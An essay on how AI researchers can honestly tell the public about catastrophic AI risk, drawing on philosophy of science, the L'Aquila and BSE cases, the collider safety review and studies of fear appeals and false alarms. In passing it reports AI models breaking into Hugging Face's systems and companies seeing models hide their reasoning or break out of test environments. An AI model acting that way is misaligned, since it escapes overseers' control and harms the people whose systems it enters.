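John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, a 2018 paper about climate science, denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He worries that many people have an idealised picture of science, in which real experts never quarrel, guess or take shortcuts. If these people see how scientists actually reached a sound conclusion, they may reject it, so transparency can leave the public with fewer true beliefs. *Lying increases trust in science* describes a related paradox, that openness about bad news lowers trust, but proposes teaching people a more realistic picture of science.

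Moore (2018) replied with a comparison from medicine. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. One reason was a fear that patients would kill themselves, though the doctors had no good evidence for this. Moore concludes that people worry about the public's distrust of experts and forget how often experts distrust the public. When researchers repeated the survey in 1977, 97% of doctors preferred to tell. Like the doctors in the first survey, a researcher who decides that the anxious stranger couldn't bear an honest answer is usually guessing.

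Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as a form of paternalism. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, observes that John's argument concerns communication by institutions. A panel of hundreds of scientists has no single view to report sincerely, so it makes some sense to judge its reports by whether they leave readers with true beliefs. The argument is less relevant when someone asks a cousin who researches AI what they think, because the cousin has a view of their own.

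John proposes that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means letting the effect they want a statement to have decide whether they make it. Both of the imaginary researchers would break this rule if they gave in to temptation. The one on the train would be saying "it'll be fine" because they want the stranger to feel better, and the sceptic would be talking up the danger because they want the rules to pass. So John would probably object to both, even though he denies any general duty of honesty. His view does make it easier to justify declining to answer, since he recognises no basic duty of openness.

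Lepoutre goes further than John and defends some deliberate falsehoods, if they educate. A simplified or exaggerated claim can leave people with a more accurate picture overall if it makes an important truth easier to see. In one of his examples, the dissenting members of a scientific panel agree to keep quiet because the public greatly underestimates how much climate scientists agree, and their silence would bring the public's view closer to the truth. He doesn't defend every useful falsehood, and he shares the misgivings about Anthony Fauci, the American health official who played down the value of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to save them for hospital staff.

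The panel example doesn't apply to AI catastrophe, because experts have no consensus for the public to underestimate. The sceptic wouldn't educate anyone by exaggerating the danger, either. The typical American in the Rethink Priorities survey already gave a far higher figure than the sceptic's, so exaggerating would move listeners further from what the sceptic believes. Simplifications are harmless if the listener recognises them as such. A speaker can say that an AI system "wants" to stay switched on, for example, if they add that this is a loose way of talking.

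### The cost of being wrong

A subtler reason to let consequences affect what one says comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. He argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide when they have enough. How much they need depends on how bad a mistake would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. For example, a factory can approve a batch of belt buckles on weaker evidence than it would need for a batch of medicine.

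The question arises as soon as a researcher answers in words instead of giving a number. Suppose they must say either "AI is a real danger" or "AI isn't a real danger". Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *A* the harm done by a needless warning and *B* the harm done by failing to warn when the danger is real. Warning is the better choice when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

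If a missed warning is 99 times as bad as a needless one, researchers should call AI a real danger when they put the probability of catastrophe above 1%. A researcher who puts it at 30% should then give the warning, and one who puts it at 0.1% should not. If a missed warning is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01% and both should give the warning, though neither has changed their estimate. A listener who hears only "it's a real danger" can't tell whether the speaker thinks catastrophe is likely, or unlikely but bad enough to warn about.

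The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting the probability and letting other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this, pointing out that to state a probability is itself to accept a claim on incomplete evidence. This is a serious difficulty with AI, because a researcher may be able to defend any figure from 5% to 30% and has to choose what to say. Still, a rough number separates the forecast from the value judgement much better than the word "danger" does.

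Researchers do better to state the probability and the stakes separately than to treat inductive risk as a reason to round the probability up. A researcher who believes the chance of extinction is 0.1% might say 1%, reasoning that underestimating it would be far worse than overestimating it. But the listener will also consider how bad extinction would be, so its severity will be counted twice. The researcher could instead say that the chance looks like about one in a thousand and that, with more than eight billion people alive, this is equivalent to an average loss of eight million lives, which is plenty of reason for strict rules. A listener who thinks one in a thousand is too small to bother with can then disagree about the rules without having been misled about the risk.

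## What happens when experts reassure people?

A researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely can calm a worried listener by telling the truth. Saying that extinction looks like a one-in-a-thousand risk because machines will long depend on people for power and chips gives the listener a low estimate and a reason they can examine. But reassurance covers any statement intended to lower worry, whether or not the evidence supports it. "They'd never let it get that far" may also lower worry, but it doesn't include any reasoning the listener can examine.

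A true statement should reassure people only if it shows that the danger is smaller. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected replies from people who thought the alarm was overdone. Some said the attack was a marketing stunt, and others said the models weren't sentient. The second point may well be right, but a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care whether the models taking it are sentient. The column, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, calls such arguments "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

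### L'Aquila, 2009

By late March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy, for months. A local technician was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas, a method seismologists didn't accept. Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent a panel of experts to the city for a meeting on 31 March.

The scientists were fairly careful in the meeting. According to the minutes, the head of the national geophysics institute said that a large earthquake like the one of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. Others said that a run of small tremors is not a reliable sign of a big one coming.

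Residents heard a different message from officials. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* quotes a television interview that Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, recorded shortly before the meeting. He said the scientific community had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". This assumes that small shocks use up the strain that would otherwise cause a big one. Most seismologists reject that idea, because even hundreds of small earthquakes release only a tiny fraction of the energy of a large one. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine, De Bernardinis recommended a local red. Officials then told a press conference that minor shocks did not raise the risk of a major one.

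Six days later, at 3:30 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outdoors after a tremor and stayed there. Relatives of the dead testified that people had felt shocks that night but stayed in bed because of what officials had told them.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. According to Eos, the accusation was that the seven had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured the population, and so had contributed to 29 of the deaths. Much of the world's press misreported the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In October 2012 a judge sentenced each of the seven to six years in prison. In a 943-page explanation quoted by Physics World, the judge blamed them for "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation"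 that Bertolaso had ordered.

On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a link between the meeting and what residents did, that the scientists couldn't be held responsible for De Bernardinis's words, and that their own opinions had been correct (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). In November 2014 the appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

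The acquittals seem right, since "unlikely, but we can't rule it out" is a sound estimate and "no danger" isn't. But the sound estimate did residents little good in the minutes. They needed to hear that a large earthquake was improbable that week but still possible, and that an old stone house was a bad place to be if one came. That advice would have given them no reason to abandon their custom. Researchers at frontier labs could be in the scientists' position if a spokesperson turns "our tests found no sign of this" into "the model is safe". The researchers would then have good reason to correct the claim, at least when a relative asks.

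### "Beef is safe"

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it. As a precaution, the government banned the riskiest parts of the animal from human food, while ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, in whom it causes a fatal illness called variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

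By the time a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in 2000, more than 80 people were dead or dying, most of them young. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government did not lie, but believed the risk to people was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The summary calls the resulting campaign of reassurance "a mistake".

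The BSE Inquiry's account shows that officials misled the public while believing what they said. They thought beef was safe if slaughterhouses removed certain parts of the cattle, which were banned because BSE might infect people. Some statements left out that condition, so the public took "beef is safe" to mean that people couldn't catch BSE. Evidence then accumulated that BSE was not behaving like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that doesn't seem to harm people. The government didn't conceal this evidence, but the inquiry found that it never told the public that infection now looked more likely. When the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, the public felt betrayed and trusted its later statements about risk less.

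The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. Officials didn't tell the people who carried out and enforced the precautions that human lives might depend on them, and the inquiry found that enforcement was less rigorous because so many people believed the disease was harmless to humans. Engineers at an AI company who believed their systems were harmless could likewise come to treat safety checks as a formality.

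Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than the tens of thousands some scientists feared in the late 1990s. The risk to any one person eating beef was small. A minister could have said in 1990 that the danger to people was probably remote, that nobody could exclude it, and that this was why the ban mattered. All of that would still have been true after the announcement of 1996. BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that Stephen Dorrell, then the health secretary, had instead said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", which he later called a mistake. The Independent reports that scientific advisers had repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid alarming people, and the inquiry wanted them to stop.

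### The collider

Physicists used almost the same words as Dorrell about the Large Hadron Collider, and had much better grounds. Before this particle accelerator near Geneva started up in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a tiny black hole, or an exotic form of matter, that would consume the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, asked five physicists to review the danger.

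The physicists' main argument that the Large Hadron Collider is safe needs little theory. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been striking the Earth for 4.5 billion years, some with far more energy than the collider can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete collider programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun, without destroying either.

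The review addresses a gap in the comparison. Anything a cosmic ray creates would usually fly straight through the Earth, whereas two beams meeting head-on could create a black hole slow enough to stay. The physicists replied that such black holes should, in theory, evaporate almost instantly. If they didn't, electrically charged ones from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and even uncharged ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. The Earth and those stars have survived. The review concludes that microscopic black holes "present no conceivable danger".

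Four of the five authors worked at CERN and so had an interest in the answer. A panel of outside physicists, named in the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, therefore checked the work, and the full committee of 20 unanimously agreed with it. CERN (2008) then quoted its director general calling any suggestion of risk "pure fiction".

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected that a safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then:

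P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

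Such mistakes do happen. An analysis for an earlier American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put one risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in it after the collider had run for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been left to notice. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion.

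For the Geneva collider, Ord and colleagues imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. This seems too severe, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't give a collider a way to destroy the planet. Ord and colleagues themselves praise the use of several separate arguments, since the others can still hold if one fails. The collider has run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because a machine with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster would almost certainly have run without harm too.

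AI has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because nature has not been producing superintelligences for billions of years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities people claim for AI risk are "very far from tiny", so it is wrong to dismiss the concern as a fuss over minute odds.

The formula is still useful to an AI researcher with a low estimate. Suppose a sceptic's argument implies a 0.1% chance of extinction, but the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong, they would fall back on the 5% that many colleagues give. Their overall estimate should then be about 0.6%. With the same doubt and the same fallback, a worried colleague whose argument implies 30% should lower their estimate to 27.5%. A sceptic who has made this allowance can honestly give the low number.

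### Will people panic?

Officials often justify reassurance by saying that the truth would cause panic. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) reviews about fifty years of disaster research and finds that people rarely lose control, even when terrified. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. Clarke concedes that nobody has done a full statistical survey and that stampedes and needless scares sometimes happen.

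One of the cases is the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. Guests queued calmly at the exits, and the pushing began only when smoke and flames reached the room. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner.

This research is about fires, floods and earthquakes, where people can do something within minutes. A relative who hears about AI catastrophe has no such immediate action to take, and is more likely to lose sleep worrying than to riot. Fear of mass panic is therefore a poor reason to withhold an honest answer, but the research doesn't show that an honest answer is harmless.

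The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has long warned officials against reassuring people too much. CDC's *CERC* (2014), a manual on communicating in emergencies, advises them to say what they know, what they don't know and how they are finding out. It also tells them never to promise an outcome they can't control, and warns that hiding bad news makes the public more likely to be angry and uncooperative. A checklist, CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, gives the aim as "calm concern". CDC's training slides, *Psychology of a Crisis*, recommend stating continued concern before any good news. An AI researcher sceptical of catastrophic risk could follow this by saying "it's worth taking seriously, and I think it's very unlikely". However, the advice is for officials in an emergency, who usually learn fairly soon whether they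 were right, while an AI researcher may have to wait decades.

### What the vaccine experiments found

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague reassurance with openness in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's press release, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, says that vague messages also reduced willingness, a stronger claim than the paper's abstract makes.

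In these experiments, candour about the drawbacks of a useful vaccine made some people reluctant to take it. With AI, the likely downside of candour is that listeners will worry more.

An expert's confidence does the most damage when events contradict it. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine an announcement about a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Some heard that it was 60% effective, others that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow anything more precise. At first, both groups trusted the speaker equally. Everyone then learned that the true figure was nearer 40%, and trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further in the group that had heard the single figure. The range had been wrong too, but admitting uncertainty still protected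 the speaker somewhat. Stedtnitz et al. found something similar in a survey experiment with 2,165 people, where giving a range had little downside at first and softened the effect of later bad news.

Exaggerating doubt also does harm. In 2025, contrary to its earlier advice, the CDC began telling Americans that a link between vaccines and autism couldn't be ruled out, although research has found none. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment that tested the new wording on nearly 3,000 Americans. The wording lowered both their willingness to vaccinate and their trust in health authorities, according to the University of Erfurt, which took part in the research. A researcher who is sure that today's chatbots can't seize power shouldn't pretend to be unsure to sound modest.

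### Distress, and comfort that is true

There is little direct evidence on how much hearing about AI catastrophe distresses people. Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people and reported very high rates of existential anxiety about AI, but a single survey can't show whether hearing about catastrophe caused it. Climate change offers a rough comparison. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was failing them, so empty reassurance from officials might well make it worse.

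Medicine has better evidence on what happens when experts give bad news. Enzinger and colleagues (2015) studied 590 patients with advanced cancer and found that those whose doctors had told them how long they might live were no sadder or more anxious than the rest. Doctors may have been franker with patients who seemed able to cope, so this doesn't prove that frankness is harmless. Pincus and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies of reassurance by family doctors. Clear explanations tended to leave patients less worried and sometimes in better health later, while the results for warmth and general encouragement were mixed. People who are anxious about AI may likewise get more relief from understanding why experts disagree than from warmth or general encouragement.

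Some comforting statements about AI are true on almost any view of the risk. Worrying doesn't make anyone safer, so a parent who stops reading about AI and spends the evening with the children isn't neglecting a duty. If someone has read online that everyone will certainly be dead by 2030, a researcher can tell them that nobody has the track record to know that. A researcher can also say that being frightened isn't a sign of foolishness, since most Americans are at least somewhat concerned about AI.

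Other reassurance depends on how high a researcher thinks the risk is, but most researchers can offer it honestly. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, or even 30%, thinks humanity will probably survive and can say so, as long as they don't use "probably" to hide the size of the risk. Ordinary plans also still make sense. A student who finishes a degree will have decades to use what she learned if no catastrophe comes, and if one does, the degree will be a small part of what she loses. This isn't a reason to choose any particular degree, because AI may change the jobs it leads to.

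"Good people are working on it" is true, but offering it as reassurance is honest only if the speaker expects the work to succeed. "We can always switch it off" is worse, since only about a third of the experts in Field's survey agreed with it. A researcher with no good news can still say that they worry too and, if it's true, that they have booked a holiday for next summer.

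## Do frightening answers move people or wear them out?

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 30% will frighten some people by answering honestly, however gently they do it. Some of their colleagues would welcome this because they think nobody acts on a danger that doesn't frighten them. Others expect frightened people to stop listening, or think the public has heard so many warnings that another will make no difference. Psychologists have tested these ideas since the 1950s, mostly with messages about health and safety.

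### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. An honest answer meant only to inform isn't a fear appeal, but it may cause the same reactions.

The best-known account of those reactions is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, listeners first judge how bad the danger is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider efficacy, meaning whether a remedy works and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they have a workable remedy try to deal with the danger, while those who see nothing useful to do try to get rid of the fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists some of the ways they do this, including avoiding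 the subject, playing down the danger and rejecting the message.

Frightening people about AI catastrophe seems unlikely to work well, because the threat is enormous and an individual can do little about it. Witte's model predicts that many listeners will change the subject or decide that the researcher is exaggerating.

Frightening messages work better in experiments than the model suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in all. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which put the average recipient further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

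Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't. The messages therefore still worked without one, and the study found no condition in which they backfired. They did more to promote actions people take once, such as getting a vaccination, than habits people have to keep up. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, so researchers who want to persuade people have no reason to describe the end of the world in detail.

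Dolores Albarracín, who led the meta-analysis, called the effect of fear small in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) and advised against relying on fear alone. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute among scholars that the meta-analysis did not settle. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) looked only at experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. They found that threat changed what people did only when efficacy was high. Their test fits Witte's model more closely but rests on far fewer studies. In the larger analysis, messages with and without efficacy statements came from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. For a danger like AI, with no sure remedy, the effect of fear on behaviour could be small or nil.

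Most of this research followed people only briefly. Where Tannenbaum and colleagues give the timing, about 80% of samples were measured on the same day as the message, and only 27 samples more than two weeks later. Researchers also study behaviour much less than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version made no difference.

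A voter who is worried about AI can tell a representative that they want safety standards. Anyone can do that, and they only need to do it once, which fits what the meta-analysis found. But nobody can promise that it will work, and a researcher who implied otherwise to make the message more effective would be misleading the voter.

### Gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, since no individual can remove the threat. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. The exercise that presented gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other exercise.

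At the end of the survey, everyone could choose to do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers had a real tree planted for each completed page. People who had read the gloomy messages completed fewer pages than those who had read Dickens.

Either despair or impatience could explain the drop in tree planting, because the exercises that reduced it were also the ones that took longest. After the team adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other exercises increased planting. The gloomy messages also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change.

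Willingness to share is only an intention, while the number-checking was actual behaviour, though it took just a few minutes. If people respond to AI in the same way, someone who hears a frightening answer may be more likely to repeat it to friends than to do anything about it that takes effort. That would fit how Coxon's warning spread, since reposting takes a second.

### Does repetition dull the response?

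People who say the public has "alarm fatigue" may mean that people stop responding to warnings they hear too often, that they stop responding when earlier warnings don't come true, or that worrying about one danger leaves them less able to worry about others. Each claim needs its own evidence and, if true, would give researchers a different reason to hold back.

Alarm fatigue, in the strict sense, means that people respond less to warnings because they have received so many. Some of the best evidence for it comes from hospitals. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose computers reminded them about care their patients needed. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one, and they accepted even fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

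Warnings on cigarette packets wear out more slowly. Hitchman and colleagues (2014) followed smokers in Canada and the United States for nine years. Based on the smokers' own reports, Canada's picture warnings lost some of their effect over that time but remained more effective than the small text warnings on American packets.

Clinicians and smokers see the same warnings many times a day, while few people hear a researcher talk about extinction more than a few times a year. Repetition can even help a claim, since people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Coxon's warning about AI spread furthest even though others had come before it. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which the same people hear warnings about AI repeatedly, so the idea that such warnings wear people out remains untested. It is still plausible that people tire of a relative who brings up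 extinction whenever the family meets.

### Do false alarms dull it?

The false-alarm effect occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones did not come true. Tornadoes are a good test because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher false-alarm rate, after allowing for other differences. A rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

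The study covered nineteen years and measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than answers to a questionnaire, but it could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Surveys that asked people how they responded have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and found no such link. In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the actual rate in their county. This is a problem for the theory, which assumes that people notice false alarms and learn from them.

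LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied the same problem in an experiment. Participants imagined that they were responsible for a town's roads and decided each night whether to pay for salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that turned out to be warm. People made worse decisions when this false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

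This result is encouraging for researchers who give a number. After a mild night, a road manager who was told only to salt the roads may feel that the forecaster was wrong, but one who was told there was a 30% chance of frost isn't surprised. However, the participants made many decisions and soon saw how each one turned out, whereas someone who hears an estimate of the risk from AI may wait decades for a single outcome.

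### When is a warning false?

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics still cite the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous. But OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and it had released the model in stages partly to find out whether misuse would occur.

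The same difficulty arises with any warning that gives a low probability. Suppose a listener can't decide between a researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, and a sceptic who says 0.1%, and gives each an even chance of being right. If the decade passes safely, the listener should lower the first researcher's chance of being right only slightly:

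0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

Both researchers thought a safe decade was the most likely outcome, so it hardly helps the listener choose between them. If the first researcher had said 99%, the listener's confidence in them would fall from 50% to about 1% by the same calculation. It would be reasonable to call that warning a false alarm, but unfair to say the same of the 10% warning.

Nobody will ever look back on an extinction warning that came true, so every such warning in the historical record will look like a false alarm, whether the danger was large or negligible. The record therefore can't show whether the next warning is true or false, and being impossible to disprove while people are still alive is a poor reason to believe a warning.

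Warnings can also look false because people acted on them. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and they could point to countries that had done much less and also had few failures. If AI companies adopt strict safeguards and no catastrophe follows, people will probably have the same argument.

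Dates cause a different problem. If someone says that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and later changes this to 2035, listeners may suspect that the date will keep moving. That suspicion is fair if the date always moves later and the speaker never explains why. But forecasters should revise when they learn something new, and progress can also come faster than forecast. A researcher who gives a date can make later revisions easier to judge by saying at the time what would change it.

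Some warnings about AI can be checked sooner. A researcher who fears loss of control might predict that models will learn to hide their reasoning or break out of test environments. Companies have reported such behavior, which supports part of the argument but doesn't show that catastrophe will follow. If models had become more capable without behaving this way, that would have counted against the argument.

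### Does one worry crowd out another?

The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry." In 2006, she described farmers in Argentina whose concern about the climate fell as their concern about politics rose. On this view, someone who starts to worry about extinction must worry less about something else.

Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain before and during the pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020, and found that COVID-19 had not displaced their belief that climate change was real and serious. Sisco and colleagues (2023), a team that included Weber, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose. But people did not worry about climate change less, and worry about one threat tended to spread to others. People seem to have a limited supply of attention rather than of worry.

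Critics of extinction talk make a similar claim about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that described such narratives as "not constructive" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues the opposite, that concern about one risk from AI usually adds to concern about the others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, everyone then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and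 how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all of these.

The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
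| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. Only the fall of 0.42 in May favours the critics, and it just missed significance after the correction. It did not reappear in the larger June sample. All groups in the June experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

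Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read the headlines and report no later survey, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a week. They also acknowledge that their question about capability may have conflated the likelihood of a harm with its size. Still, they ran the experiment three times on large samples and registered their predictions in advance, and their evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses is convincing. Someone who answers a relative's question about extinction needn't worry that the answer will make the relative indifferent to deepfakes.

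In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. An individual can worry about both, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. Talk of extinction could still displace other subjects there, as the critics in Noema feared.

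The evidence on institutions is thinner. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, an essay by someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about extinction, looked at what happened after the warnings of spring 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit concerned existential dangers, and internet searches about copyright seemed to fall somewhat when searches about existential risk rose.

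The essay admits that each piece of evidence is weak. Funding for the Algorithmic Justice League might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, and a few months is too short for foundations to change their priorities. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that such talk caused a large, immediate diversion of money or lawmaking.

### Fear, hope and jobs

Other researchers have tested which ways of talking about AI risk worry people or make them want to act. Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version emphasized the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to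 hope. A fourth group served as a control.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, as measured on a scale from 1 to 7. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were about a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". The article also increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development.

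Support for a federal agency to regulate AI followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support, and the average was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences among the three were too small to distinguish from chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's result partly to its readers' stronger belief that regulation would work, which fits Witte's emphasis on efficacy. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which suggests that a more alarming answer is not always more persuasive.

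Both the frightening and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and to start a conversation about them within six months. Roniger didn't check whether they later did either. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Since each tone had only one article, some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

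Hope has its critics too, even though the hopeful version seems the obvious choice for someone who wants regulation. In *Wages of Fear*, McQueen (2018) argues that fear appeals about climate change have more strengths than their opponents think, and that appeals to hope have dangers their supporters have overlooked. A researcher who sees few promising efforts also has a simpler reason to avoid the hopeful version, since they don't believe it.

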